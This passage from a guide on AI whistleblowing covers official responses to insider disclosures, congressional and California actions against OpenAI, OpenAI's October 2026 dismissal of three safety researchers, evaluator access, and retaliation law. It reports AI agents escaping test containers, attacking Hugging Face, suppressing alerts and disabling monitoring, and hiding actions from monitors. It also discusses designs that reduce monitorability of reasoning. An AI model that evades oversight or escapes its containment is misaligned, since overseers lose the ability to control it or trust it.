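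An assessment also depends on which records the assessor could see. Casar complained that the Hugging Face investigators could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, although agents had begun using message boards in May. An official therefore can't take a lack of findings about May in their report as evidence that nothing went wrong that month.

### Deciding how fast to move

The only emergency in the tester's case is the password, which may still work. The deputy should have someone warn the two companies that day. The next step is to demand that the developer preserve its logs, because the tester's managers know what the backup contains. An expert can consider later whether the agent meant to deceive anyone.

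An imminent release or tests that are still running would also make a case urgent. According to Casar, OpenAI's security systems flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July, but the company let the tests continue each time. An official who heard about the first flag would have had about two weeks to prevent the attack on Hugging Face.

It isn't clear what the official could have done in that time. The Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour, according to the Institute for Law & AI. The Attorney General could have asked a judge for an emergency order, but he would have needed evidence of a legal violation. A phone call to the company's top lawyer might have worked better, if only because it would have made the warning much harder to ignore.

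### Asking the company without revealing who spoke

The safest request is one the office might have made anyway. The transparency report is public, so the deputy could ask the company to substantiate each safety claim in it and to produce the logs of all agent tests from that period, including backups. He could send the same request to other developers. Those logs would include the file he wants, but the request would not single it out.

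A broad request takes longer to answer and makes it easier for the company to hide a damaging document. The deputy can partly make up for this by keeping the file's name to himself. If the company produces thousands of logs but leaves that one out, he can demand it by name.

This would protect an unknown source better than it protects the tester, because her manager has read her memo and will probably think of her when the letter arrives. The deputy should tell her lawyer before he sends the letter, so that she can record her current duties, pay and performance reviews.

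He could also remind the company that the law forbids retaliation. Managers would learn from the reminder that an employee had spoken, so sending it would be a mistake if they didn't already suspect that. In the tester's case, the reminder is probably worth sending.

### A government office for AI disclosures

Officials would find AI disclosures easier to handle if they received them every week. *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025), a comment on a draft of California's frontier AI report, recommended a secure government hotline or office for these disclosures, with procedures for receiving, sharing and acting on them. Bullock and Arnold thought this might matter even more than protection from retaliation. Without such a channel, they expected no clear chain of command and thought officials might ignore critical information.

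They argued that companies would benefit too, because a specialist office would be less likely to leak trade secrets to competitors. Insiders would have more reason to think someone would use what they had risked their careers to report.

The proposal's main weakness is that an office can understand a report and still be unable to act on it. The Institute for Law & AI finds that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene if a company has broken no law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. A hotline would change neither. It would also gather many companies' secrets in one place, which would attract spies. A hostile administration could leave it understaffed, which would matter most if legislators had made it the only recipient for protected disclosures.

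These objections are reasons to put the specialists inside an office that can already issue subpoenas, such as the Attorney General's, and to leave the other routes open. The EU's AI Office, which has an anonymous inbox and the power to fine, comes closest to this.

Neither the California Attorney General's hotline, which serves every industry, nor the state's Office of Emergency Services is a dedicated service for AI insiders.

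Brown (2026), in *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed For DOD*, writes that no federal programme comprehensively monitors reports of AI incidents. She describes a House subcommittee's May 2026 draft that would create one in the Defense Department. Members of the armed forces, civilian staff, contractors and subcontractors could make protected disclosures about AI systems that escape their guardrails or could cause unintended harm. The department would need procedures for handling classified and proprietary information.

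The draft's protection for contractors is weak. It forbids adverse contract action against someone who reports in good faith "on the basis of that report alone", so an official who had another reason could still take such action. Brown also thinks contractors might hesitate to show the department unfinished models. Even if Congress passed the draft, it would cover only AI that the department develops, buys or uses, and most of what worries insiders at frontier developers falls outside that scope.

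### What letters and subpoenas have obtained

In August 2026 Representative Greg Casar led letters to OpenAI and Anthropic about their security incidents. The Next Web counts 29 signatories on the letter to OpenAI and 22 on the letter to Anthropic. OpenAI replied on 31 August and pointed to material that it and others had already published. Casar answered that OpenAI had withheld the logs he wanted and left at least nine matters open, including how often its models had reached the internet without authorisation. His office's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026) shows that Anthropic also didn't tell him how often its models had acted outside their authorised containers.

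Casar and 19 other House Democrats wrote to OpenAI again on 29 October, after it dismissed three safety researchers. They sent 11 sets of questions and set a deadline of 13 November, according to *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers* (Constantin, 2026). They asked what the researchers had shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to oversight bodies. They also wanted Altman to promise not to fire people who share safety information, and to keep OpenAI's most capable models paused until independent oversight existed.

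No reply to the October letter has become public, although OpenAI may have answered privately. The letter's only known result so far is publicity. The August letter produced a written answer, which the lawmakers could later compare with news reports.

OpenAI signed its agreements with outside assessors three days after the deadline. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* says OpenAI admitted that political pressure had forced it to sign. But the article quotes OpenAI as saying only that the assessments support the company's commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement between AI companies and President Trump. This is weak evidence that Casar's letter changed anything.

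California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, got further because he could compel answers. His office subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September and sued it on 16 November. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the office accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), citing the complaint, reports that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Casar had asked for a similar figure and had not received it.

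Even a subpoena has limits. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that OpenAI still hasn't answered detailed questions about the incidents, according to Bonta's office. In *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), an OpenAI spokesman told the Associated Press that the suit singles the company out over a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that the company has engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

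The suit has produced information but no penalty yet. Bonta wants court orders, restitution, the surrender of profits, and $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for each violation of the state's Unfair Competition Law. If a judge counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each entity, the penalties would total $400,000. A judge could count many more violations, such as one for each person OpenAI misled. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models could also cost it far more.

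Bonta based the suit partly on OpenAI's own publications, including its early October report that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Nobody has reported that an insider's disclosure prompted the suit. Bonta's office is now inviting anyone with relevant information to come forward.

House Democrats will soon be able to do more than write letters, because their party takes control of both chambers, and gains their subpoena power, on 3 January 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). Casar would still need a committee to issue a subpoena. Many of the plans that Hendrix and Jackson list from late November concern Nvidia's chief executive, so OpenAI's dismissals will have to compete for attention.

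### What the hearings produced

On 17 September 2024, a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee heard from four AI insiders. Two were from OpenAI. Helen Toner had served on its board, and William Saunders, a former researcher, had signed the "Right to Warn" letter. Saunders testified that for long periods, weaknesses in OpenAI's security would have let him or hundreds of other engineers steal its most advanced models. He also thought AI as capable as people might arrive in as little as three years.

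The senators could do little with the forecast except judge how plausible it was. The security claim was an observation that OpenAI's access records could have confirmed or disproved, but no senator is known to have obtained those records. The hearing produced testimony and publicity, but no one has publicly traced any penalty or change at OpenAI to it. Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, later co-sponsored the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. The hearing may have influenced him, but so may the news about OpenAI's exit agreements.

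BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts* lists 106 speakers over ten hours, and 45 official documents, for the New York City Council's much larger hearing on 5 October 2026. Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns 'we are racing to build and grow our own* (2026) reports that representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta testified under oath. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI sent nobody despite a subpoena, and Speaker Julie Menin said she would ask a judge to enforce it, according to The Business Times.

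Menin asked each representative to quantify the risk of the worst catastrophe. KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) quotes Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI, who didn't know and thought it made no difference whether the chance was 1% or 20%, because neither was acceptable. Menin called this "flippant at best", but investigators could not have used documents to disprove any number Dwyer might have given. A better question for a sworn witness is how many times the company's models have escaped their test environments, because investigators can check the answer.

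The hearing produced a long public record and much publicity, and drew attention to Menin's proposal to reward whistleblowers. Press reports of the hearing mention no internal company documents, penalties or changes in practice.

### The complaint that had a regulator and the one that didn't

In the summer of 2024, OpenAI insiders complained that exit agreements might stop staff from talking to the SEC, which has a rule against such restrictions. They also complained that OpenAI had rushed safety tests of its GPT-4 Omni model to meet a May launch date. The Portland Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024) reports that Senator Chuck Grassley raised both complaints with Altman. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

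Rushed testing may have broken a voluntary safety pledge that OpenAI made to the White House in 2023, but no agency had a clear duty to enforce it. A group of senators also asked about safety and the agreements, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI*. Without a subpoena or a new law, Congress could do little about the testing complaint beyond sending letters.

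The complaint about the agreements has led to no announced penalty either, and OpenAI had begun to change the agreements before the insiders complained. The SEC rarely confirms or denies that it is investigating, so outsiders can't tell whether it never opened an investigation, has closed one or is still investigating.

### When a politician uses the source

In his first public reaction to the October dismissals, quoted by Common Dreams, Casar said, "Looks like they're firing whistleblowers," and asked, "What are they hiding?" He had recently introduced a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to pause advanced AI development. He may have sincerely wanted to help the researchers, but the dismissals also helped him argue for his bill.

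The congressman's description of the researchers as whistleblowers was risky for them because people who hear it may assume that they leaked something. OpenAI accused them of mishandling sensitive information, and they say they never shared its confidential information outside the company.

All the signatories of the October letter were Democrats, which makes it easier for Republicans to ignore. The House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident* (2026) describes a joint request made on 3 August, in which a subcommittee's Republican chairman and its senior Democrat asked OpenAI to explain how its models had got around safeguards and why nobody had noticed sooner. Because the request came from both parties, neither could dismiss it as the other's campaign. What they learned has not become public, so it is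 unclear whether working together got them better answers.

A congressional aide can protect a source from some of this by letting the source's lawyer read any public statement about her before the member's office releases it.

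## Leak investigations and the OpenAI dismissals of October 2026

Even if an official keeps a source's name out of every letter, the source's employer may still identify her from its own records. It may start looking as soon as it learns that someone has talked.

### How a company identifies a source

Investigators usually start with a list of the people who knew the disclosed fact and then shorten it. Suppose 60 employees could open the logs in the tester's case and nine did so that month. If the official's letter also mentions something said at a meeting that only four of the nine attended, the company can narrow the list to those four before it searches any phones.

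Access records list who opened, printed or downloaded a file. The wording of a leaked document can narrow the search further, because a quoted sentence may have appeared only in a draft that five people received. Some companies circulate slightly different copies so they can trace a quotation to a single copy. Investigators also search calendars, email and work chats for contact with the suspected recipient of the leak.

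Frontier developers hire people to investigate leaks. Futurism's *OpenAI Fires Researchers for Leaking Information* describes an early 2024 job advertisement from OpenAI for an "insider risk investigator", whose duties included analysing anomalous activity. According to thezvi, Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed that spring, said that a team had gone through all his communications.

All these methods can point to the wrong person. An access record shows that someone opened a file, but not that they told anyone about it. The real source may have heard the fact over lunch and never opened the file. Contact with outside evaluators is especially weak evidence against safety researchers, whose jobs may include it.

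If an employee reports to an official anonymously, the official can't reveal her name, but her employer can still identify her from evidence it already holds. The tester's memo would be enough to identify her. Investigators searching a phone for chats with a journalist may also find a report emailed to the Attorney General. If the company asks to see a phone that holds messages to a lawyer or an official, the employee should tell the company about them and ask to speak to her lawyer before anyone reads them.

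Section 980 of California's Labor Code generally forbids employers to ask for employees' personal messages, but they may ask for messages they reasonably believe are relevant to an investigation of misconduct. They can use those messages only for that investigation or a related proceeding. A company could more easily justify asking for chats with one named person than for everything on an employee's phone.

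Trying to identify a whistleblower can be misconduct. In 2016 Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, asked the bank's security team to find out who had written an anonymous letter criticising a senior hire. The team failed, but British regulators fined Staley £642,430 in 2018 for the attempt. They had that power because they supervise banks. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to offer an anonymous reporting channel, but it doesn't expressly forbid them from trying to identify someone who uses it.

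Investigators' instructions to witnesses can also break the law. In 2015 the SEC fined the engineering company KBR $130,000 for making witnesses in internal inquiries sign a confidentiality statement. The statement threatened them with discipline if they discussed the matter with outsiders without the legal department's approval.

### From a research proposal to three dismissals

The best-documented leak investigation at a frontier developer ended on 1 October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Much of this section relies on reporting by The Wall Street Journal, which interviewed the researchers and obtained comments from OpenAI.

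The dispute grew out of their work on monitorability, or people's ability to read a model's reasoning and catch it misbehaving. Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a paper arguing that companies should preserve monitorability. Their co-authors included Wang and leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

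By the summer of 2026, staff at several companies were discussing designs that would let a model reason for longer while writing less down. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, wrote a proposal asking companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel with two dozen members, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

In August Balesni and others at OpenAI wrote a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also says he gave Greenblatt a version without company secrets, after OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it.

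Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. METR had contracted Greenblatt to help analyse the logs, and Korbak says he and Greenblatt communicated through OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. OpenAI's staff already disagreed about the inquiry. Mia Glaese, a vice president, wanted to keep the company's intellectual property from outsiders, while Korbak argued that METR would get too little access.

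On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but its thinking less visible. Pachocki called the reporting "confused", though he too warned of a race towards models that nobody can monitor. Within weeks, an OpenAI official told staff that the company was investigating the leak.

In late September, about a week before the dismissals, the security team called the three researchers into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones. It also interviewed other employees. According to Balesni, the team said it suspected Greenblatt of the leak and wanted to read the researchers' Signal chats with him. The team saw that some of the researchers had set the messages in those chats to disappear.

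OpenAI summoned the three to simultaneous meetings at 2 p.m. on 1 October and dismissed them. California's Attorney General had subpoenaed the company about the Hugging Face attack the day before, but nobody has published evidence that the two events were connected. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026), Koch and two other advocates stress that OpenAI had signed the White House Accord, which promises independent evaluation, only two days before the dismissals. The timing looks bad for OpenAI, but the leak investigation had begun before the company signed.

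The researchers wrote a letter to OpenAI, addressed to board members, the Safety and Security Committee and two other advisory groups, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. On 7 October a research leader told staff in a memo that the company strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. The researchers published the letter the next day, and OpenAI replied publicly on 9 October.

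### What the two sides agree on and what they dispute

Both sides accept that OpenAI conducted an investigation, that the researchers had used Signal, and that Wang had access to an executive's email, but they disagree about nearly everything that would explain the dismissals.

| Question | OpenAI's account | The researchers' account | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why did OpenAI dismiss them? | They broke clear policies on sensitive information, more than once | It punished them for speaking out on safety or working with outsiders | The policies and the alleged breaches |
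| Did they leak to The Information? | It investigated the leak but has not publicly named them as the source | No; Greenblatt also denies it | The source, and whether OpenAI found one |
| Was their contact with outside researchers proper? | Signal was not approved, though its use was not the only reason for the dismissals | The contact was part of their jobs, and they shared nothing confidential | The messages |
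| Did Wang misuse an executive's email? | It had no problem with the access itself | OpenAI cited repeated access; she opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it at once | What OpenAI objected to |

The reasons Korbak and Balesni say OpenAI gave them are narrower than its public explanation. In a post reproduced by The Indian Express (2026), Korbak says OpenAI blamed how he had communicated with METR and gave no details. Balesni says OpenAI told him he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations", which he took as an accusation of leaking. An employee can use an unapproved app, or talk to outsiders more than her manager likes, without revealing any secrets.

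Perhaps neither side is lying. In their letter, quoted in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, the researchers say they acted "within the working norms of the time". A team's working norms can be looser than the company's written policy, so a security department that reads the policy literally may find violations that the team's managers had tolerated for months.

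OpenAI told NPR that the mishandling went beyond the researchers' work with an outside evaluation group. It also says it found a breach of trust beyond what they describe in their letter. It hasn't said what that was, because it generally keeps employment matters private. That is a fair reason not to publish the details, but it doesn't explain why, according to the researchers, OpenAI never told them in writing what they had mishandled. Balesni publicly invited the company to write to them directly.

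Little has come out since October that would settle the matter. OpenAI hasn't publicly answered the questions that Representative Greg Casar and other House Democrats asked about the dismissals. METR has hired Greenblatt, so it evidently doesn't believe that he leaked, although it declined to comment to NPR on the dismissals. In a post that thezvi quotes, Balesni adds that in his last week he saw auditors negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access, weeks after Sam Altman had publicly promised them access like an employee's. He says he asked colleagues why the talks were necessary and nobody had a good answer.

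### If they had told a regulator

Greenblatt was an outside researcher, so SB 53 would not protect a disclosure to him even if it was true and alarming. The law may still protect what the three said inside OpenAI. Balesni's conversation with a senior executive, for example, could be protected if the executive had authority over him and he reasonably believed he was reporting a danger or violation that the act covers. He would then have to show only that the conversation contributed to his dismissal, and OpenAI would have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed him anyway.

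If one of them had instead written to California's Attorney General, SB 53 would probably not have protected a letter that only copied Balesni's proposal. The law protects reports of a violation or a catastrophic danger, and the proposal recommended an industry policy. A stronger letter would have said that OpenAI's published safety framework relied on reading its models' reasoning, and that a new design made this impossible. This example is invented, and nobody has reported that OpenAI broke its framework in this way.

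A covered employee who sent that letter with reasonable cause would be in a much better position than the three researchers. OpenAI could not lawfully dismiss her for sending it, or use her NDA or a rule about approved channels to stop her. If she had to describe the secret design to explain the violation, the federal trade-secret immunity should cover a confidential report made solely for that purpose. OpenAI's policy for raising concerns also allows such a report.

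California employers can usually dismiss staff without giving a reason, so a company that wrongly believes an employee has leaked to an outside researcher may be free to dismiss her. But section 1102.5 protects an employee whose employer suspects her, even wrongly, of reporting lawbreaking to a government agency.

A report to a regulator doesn't excuse anything else the employee has done. If she also sent the design to a journalist, or searched an executive's inbox for evidence, the company could dismiss her for that, but it would have to prove that it would have dismissed her even without the report.

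### Disappearing messages

In Signal, either person in a chat can set a timer, after which the app deletes new messages from both phones. Korbak told the Journal that this was a "basic security best practice" throughout Silicon Valley. The practice is certainly common. Employees of frontier developers are obvious targets for spies, and a thief who unlocks a stolen phone can't read deleted messages. In December 2024, the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency recommended encrypted apps such as Signal to people at high risk of being hacked, and noted that disappearing messages can enhance privacy.

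But the timer is dangerous for someone who may later have to defend herself. It deletes her messages but leaves the chat itself and other evidence that she was in contact with someone. Korbak and Balesni say they never shared confidential information, and a complete set of messages would have been the best proof of that. If the messages are gone, OpenAI can't prove that they contained secrets either, but a company can say it has lost trust in someone without much proof.

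Deleting messages can also break the law. In American courts, people who reasonably expect a lawsuit must keep evidence relevant to it. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Noland* (2021), the defendants in a pyramid-scheme case moved to Signal and turned on automatic deletion the day after they learned that the agency was investigating them. A federal judge ruled that the court could presume the missing messages would have hurt their case. Courts generally reserve that penalty for people who meant to deprive the other side of evidence, so someone who had always used a deletion timer for security would be less likely to face it than someone who turned one on after receiving a subpoena. Destroying evidence to obstruct an official investigation can be a crime.

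OpenAI could therefore have had a good reason to object to disappearing messages about the Hugging Face inquiry. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that the Attorney General opened a formal investigation of the attack in September. OpenAI might have expected lawsuits as early as July. Korbak, its main technical contact, was discussing the attack's logs with an outside investigator, and the company would be in a weak position if it let Korbak delete those discussions. However, OpenAI hasn't publicly given this as a reason for the dismissals. It is unclear when the researchers turned on the timers, or whether anyone had told them to keep their messages.

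An insider thinking of reporting to an official should keep a dated copy of everything she sends, preferably with her lawyer. If she already uses disappearing messages at work, she should ask the lawyer whether she now has to stop. Deleting old chats because a colleague has warned her of an investigation would be a mistake, even if they contain nothing worse than complaints about her boss.

### Whether the dismissals have silenced others

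Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. The three say much the same in their letter. Wang added that people at OpenAI were spreading vague rumours to discredit them.

This evidence is weak because it comes second-hand from people in a dispute with the company, who give neither names nor numbers. thezvi, who is openly sceptical of OpenAI, observed that none of its current staff had commented on the dismissals. They may have been afraid to comment, or they may not have known what the three had done. Pravda.ru's *California sues OpenAI over alleged loss of control* (2026) reports that the state's complaint accuses the company of discouraging employees from raising concerns. The Vanguard USA's longer summary of the complaint doesn't mention that accusation, so Pravda.ru's report needs checking against the court filing.

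OpenAI says that spirited and critical debates about safety happen there every day. The researchers' posts before their dismissal support this. Balesni wrote, as an OpenAI employee, that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and "very happy that I'm allowed to say" so. In July, more than a thousand employees of frontier developers signed a letter calling for slower development. So OpenAI tolerated public criticism for months, and it may be telling the truth when it says it did not dismiss the researchers for criticizing it.

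Even so, the dismissals could silence people whether or not OpenAI had good reasons for them. An employee who doesn't know what the three did wrong can't be sure of avoiding it, so her safest course is to stop talking to outsiders. Comparing how many people used OpenAI's anonymous reporting line before and after October would provide better evidence than anything published so far, although a rise could mean that staff were more worried or that they trusted the line more.

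### Rules for talking to outside evaluators

In their letter, the researchers asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with external safety organisations. Anthropic and OpenAI have since announced terms for evaluators who work on their premises, but these terms differ greatly from the rules for employees.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, announced that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access". UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, relaying a TechCrunch report, says Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the six researchers as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. Sharing is therefore the default, and the company lists the exceptions.

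NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that only employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance may speak freely to assessors from Apollo Research. If anyone else approaches the assessors, they must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. The assessors can ask to speak to more people.

| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Apollo Research |
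|---|---|---|
| Who may talk to the evaluators | Staff generally | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; others once OpenAI is involved |
| What the evaluators may publish | Their own assessments, without Anthropic's approval | Two reports, but nothing based on employee discussions unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently |
| What the company may remove | Narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and architecture details | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable |
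| What the evaluators may say about removals | What kind of material is missing and whether they agree with its removal | How the removals affect their conclusions |

An OpenAI employee who isn't on the approved list therefore can't raise a concern with Apollo in confidence. The company would learn of the approach, and probably who had made it, before Apollo had heard the concern itself. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help outside researchers find their blind spots. She also said that none of OpenAI's assessors can read its internal Slack.

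The three researchers see the new programme as a retreat from Altman's promise. OpenAI says there are no standards yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Developers have reason to worry about giving evaluators access, since an evaluator's next job may be with a rival. But access to staff and internal systems can help evaluators find flaws. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes an earlier trial in which one researcher each from METR and Redwood worked inside OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August. They were accompanied on site, used company devices, and had access to code, documents and some technical staff. They found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring.

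OpenAI's agreement with another assessor, Transluce, could matter more to insiders because it might bring their concerns to board directors. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the group will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Those findings could include concerns that approved staff share with Transluce, if the concerns bear on the alignment tests it is examining. The pilot lasts only six weeks, and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that Transluce can speak only to researchers OpenAI has approved.

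Neither company's rules make an evaluator a protected recipient under SB 53. If Anthropic punished an employee for telling METR about a failed test, she could cite the company's announcement in her defense, but not SB 53. Before a sensitive conversation, an employee at either company would benefit from getting written confirmation of whom she may speak to, on what subjects and through which app.

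Anthropic's more generous rule might not have prevented the quarrel at OpenAI either, because the quarrel began with a leak about model design, and Anthropic also keeps design details from METR. An Anthropic researcher who feared that a new architecture would hide a model's reasoning could probably tell METR that the monitors were catching less, but she would need the company's permission to explain why.

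## Proving retaliation and what can be recovered

Suppose the tester's lawyer has told the California Attorney General about the false sentence in the transparency report, and the office has asked the company for its logs. Five weeks later, the company fires her for "poor collaboration", although her last performance review was good. The law forbids the company from punishing her for this disclosure, but unless the company settles, she will have to prove that it did.

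### The parts of a claim

She must first show that she made a protected disclosure. The company will call her report a technical disagreement, so her lawyer will point to the sentence in the transparency report and the logs that contradict it. She only needs to have had reasonable cause to think the sentence broke the law.

Next, she must show that the company knew about the report, because it can't have punished her for a report it didn't know about. Anonymity therefore makes retaliation less likely but harder to prove. Section 1102.5 reduces this difficulty because it also covers employees whom the employer only suspects of reporting, but SB 53 has no such wording. Some lawyers tell the company in writing that their client has made a protected report, which gives up her anonymity but establishes when the company knew.

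The company must also have taken an adverse action against her. Dismissal, demotion and a pay cut count. Losing access to the logs may count if it seriously damages her job or prospects, but one unfriendly meeting won't.

She then has to show that the report more likely than not helped cause her dismissal. Under the "contributing factor" test, it can qualify even if the company also had other reasons. Managers rarely put a retaliatory reason in writing, so she would rely on the five-week gap, the good review, any departure from the company's usual warning procedure, and any change in its explanation.

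*The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, by Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), describes a California law that presumes retaliation if an employer acts against an employee within 90 days of the protected activity. The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence of a legitimate reason. The law covers reports under section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, but SB 53 is in a separate chapter, so the presumption may not apply to a claim made only under SB 53.

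If she proves the link, the company can still win by showing, with "clear and convincing" evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway. It must show that this is highly probable, a higher standard than "more likely than not" but a lower one than for proving a crime. It would help the company if people had complained about her collaboration before she made the report, or if it had dismissed colleagues who drew similar complaints but had reported nothing. A file of complaints that her manager started the week after the Attorney General's letter would be much less persuasive.

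### Murray v. UBS

Trevor Murray, a research strategist at the bank UBS, wrote reports on bonds backed by commercial mortgages. SEC rules required him to certify that the reports reflected his own views. In December 2011 and January 2012, he told his supervisor that two leaders of the trading desk were pressing him to slant the reports. The supervisor told him not to alienate the desk, and later recommended his removal despite having recently given him a strong review. UBS dismissed Murray about a month after his second complaint and said it was cutting jobs to save money.

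Murray sued under Sarbanes-Oxley and won at trial, but an appeals court threw out the verdict because the jury hadn't been required to find "retaliatory intent", meaning something like hostility towards him for speaking up. In *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected that requirement. An employer that treats someone worse because of a protected report breaks the law even without such hostility. If the tester's manager likes her and removes her only because her memos are awkward for the legal department, he has still retaliated. UBS argued that this would punish innocent employers. The Court answered that employers can defend themselves by showing they would have done the same to an otherwise identical employee who had reported nothing.

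UBS won again when the case went back to the Second Circuit, the appeals court that covers New York. The trial judge had told jurors that a contributing factor was anything that "tended to affect in any way" the decision to dismiss Murray. In *Murray v. UBS Sec., LLC* (2025), two of the three appeals judges held that a contributing factor must actually help cause the dismissal. They gave the example of a company that consults its lawyers about the risk of a lawsuit before dismissing a whistleblower. The whistleblower's report affected how the company reached its decision, but it may not have helped cause the dismissal.

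In his *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2025), Murray counted eight appeals courts that use the broader definition, and the Second Circuit's own list of such decisions includes one from the Ninth Circuit, which covers California. The Supreme Court declined to hear his case in November 2025. A Sarbanes-Oxley claim may therefore be slightly easier to win in San Francisco than in New York.

The case also shows that it can be hard to say whose actions count as the company's. During deliberations, the jurors asked whether "UBS" meant only the person with the final say or also someone who had contributed by not fighting for Murray. The judge told them to consider anyone who knew about Murray's complaints and affected the decision because of them. The tester would therefore want to know who spoke to whom in those five weeks, and a lawsuit would let her demand the emails.

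### Laws, deadlines and arbitration

California wrote the contributing-factor test and the clear-and-convincing defence into both SB 53 and the rules for section 1102.5. Sarbanes-Oxley takes them from an aviation law. Federal employees and employees of federal contractors can establish the link more easily, by showing that the official knew of the disclosure and acted within a reasonable time afterwards. Neither Dodd-Frank nor New York's section 740 sets out this test and defence. Courts have often required stricter proof under Dodd-Frank, and section 740 lets an employer defend itself by showing that it acted on other grounds.

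| Law | Deadline | Where the claim goes | Effect of an arbitration clause signed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Probably three years | State court | Usually sends the claim to arbitration |
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | Three years to sue for damages; one year to complain to the state Labor Commissioner | State court or the Commissioner | Usually sends a lawsuit to arbitration |
| New York Labor Law 740 | Two years | State court | Usually sends the claim to arbitration |
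| Sarbanes-Oxley | 180 days | The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), then a hearing or federal court | None; the clause is void for these claims |
| Dodd-Frank | Six years, or three from discovering the key facts, with a limit of ten | Federal court | Appeals courts have sent claims to arbitration |
| 41 U.S.C. 4712 | Three years | The agency's inspector general, then federal court | Unsettled; at least one appeals court has sent a claim to arbitration |

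The 180-day deadline for a Sarbanes-Oxley claim is the easiest to miss. The 180 days usually start when the company tells the employee of its decision, even if she stays on the payroll for another two months. An employee who spends half a year on an internal appeal can lose a good claim.

In arbitration, a private arbitrator replaces the judge and jury, usually behind closed doors and with little right of appeal. It can be faster than court, which helps someone who has lost their salary. But if the company loses, colleagues may never find out. Many employees sign arbitration clauses with their other hiring documents and don't remember them. California can't ban these clauses for claims under its own whistleblower laws, because federal arbitration law overrides such bans.

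A severance agreement can do more damage than an arbitration clause. Under its terms, the tester would usually give up her claims in return for a few months' pay, and signing it may end her California case. Her lawyer should see the agreement before she signs it.

### How long a case takes

OSHA is supposed to finish a Sarbanes-Oxley investigation within 60 days, but often takes much longer. If the Labor Department hasn't made a final decision within 180 days, the employee can move the case to federal court. Civil cases that reach trial there often take about three years. Charles Erhart, the bank auditor who copied documents for regulators, won his verdict more than six years after he sued.

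Murray's case lasted 14 years. American Banker's *UBS ordered to pay $903,000 for firing mortgage market analyst* reports that in 2017 the jury awarded him less than a third of the $3 million or more he had asked for. The judge urged both sides to settle before filing further motions, and warned of long delays from appeals and a possible retrial. When the appeals court threw out the verdict in 2025, he lost the $903,300 award and another $1.77 million for his legal bills, according to Insurance Journal (2025). In February 2026 the judge ordered a full retrial. He and UBS settled the next month, according to Law360's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC et al*, but the terms are not public.

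Most cases end much sooner than Murray's, which reached the Supreme Court. But a frontier developer can afford every appeal, and employees know this when they negotiate a settlement.

### What the federal figures show

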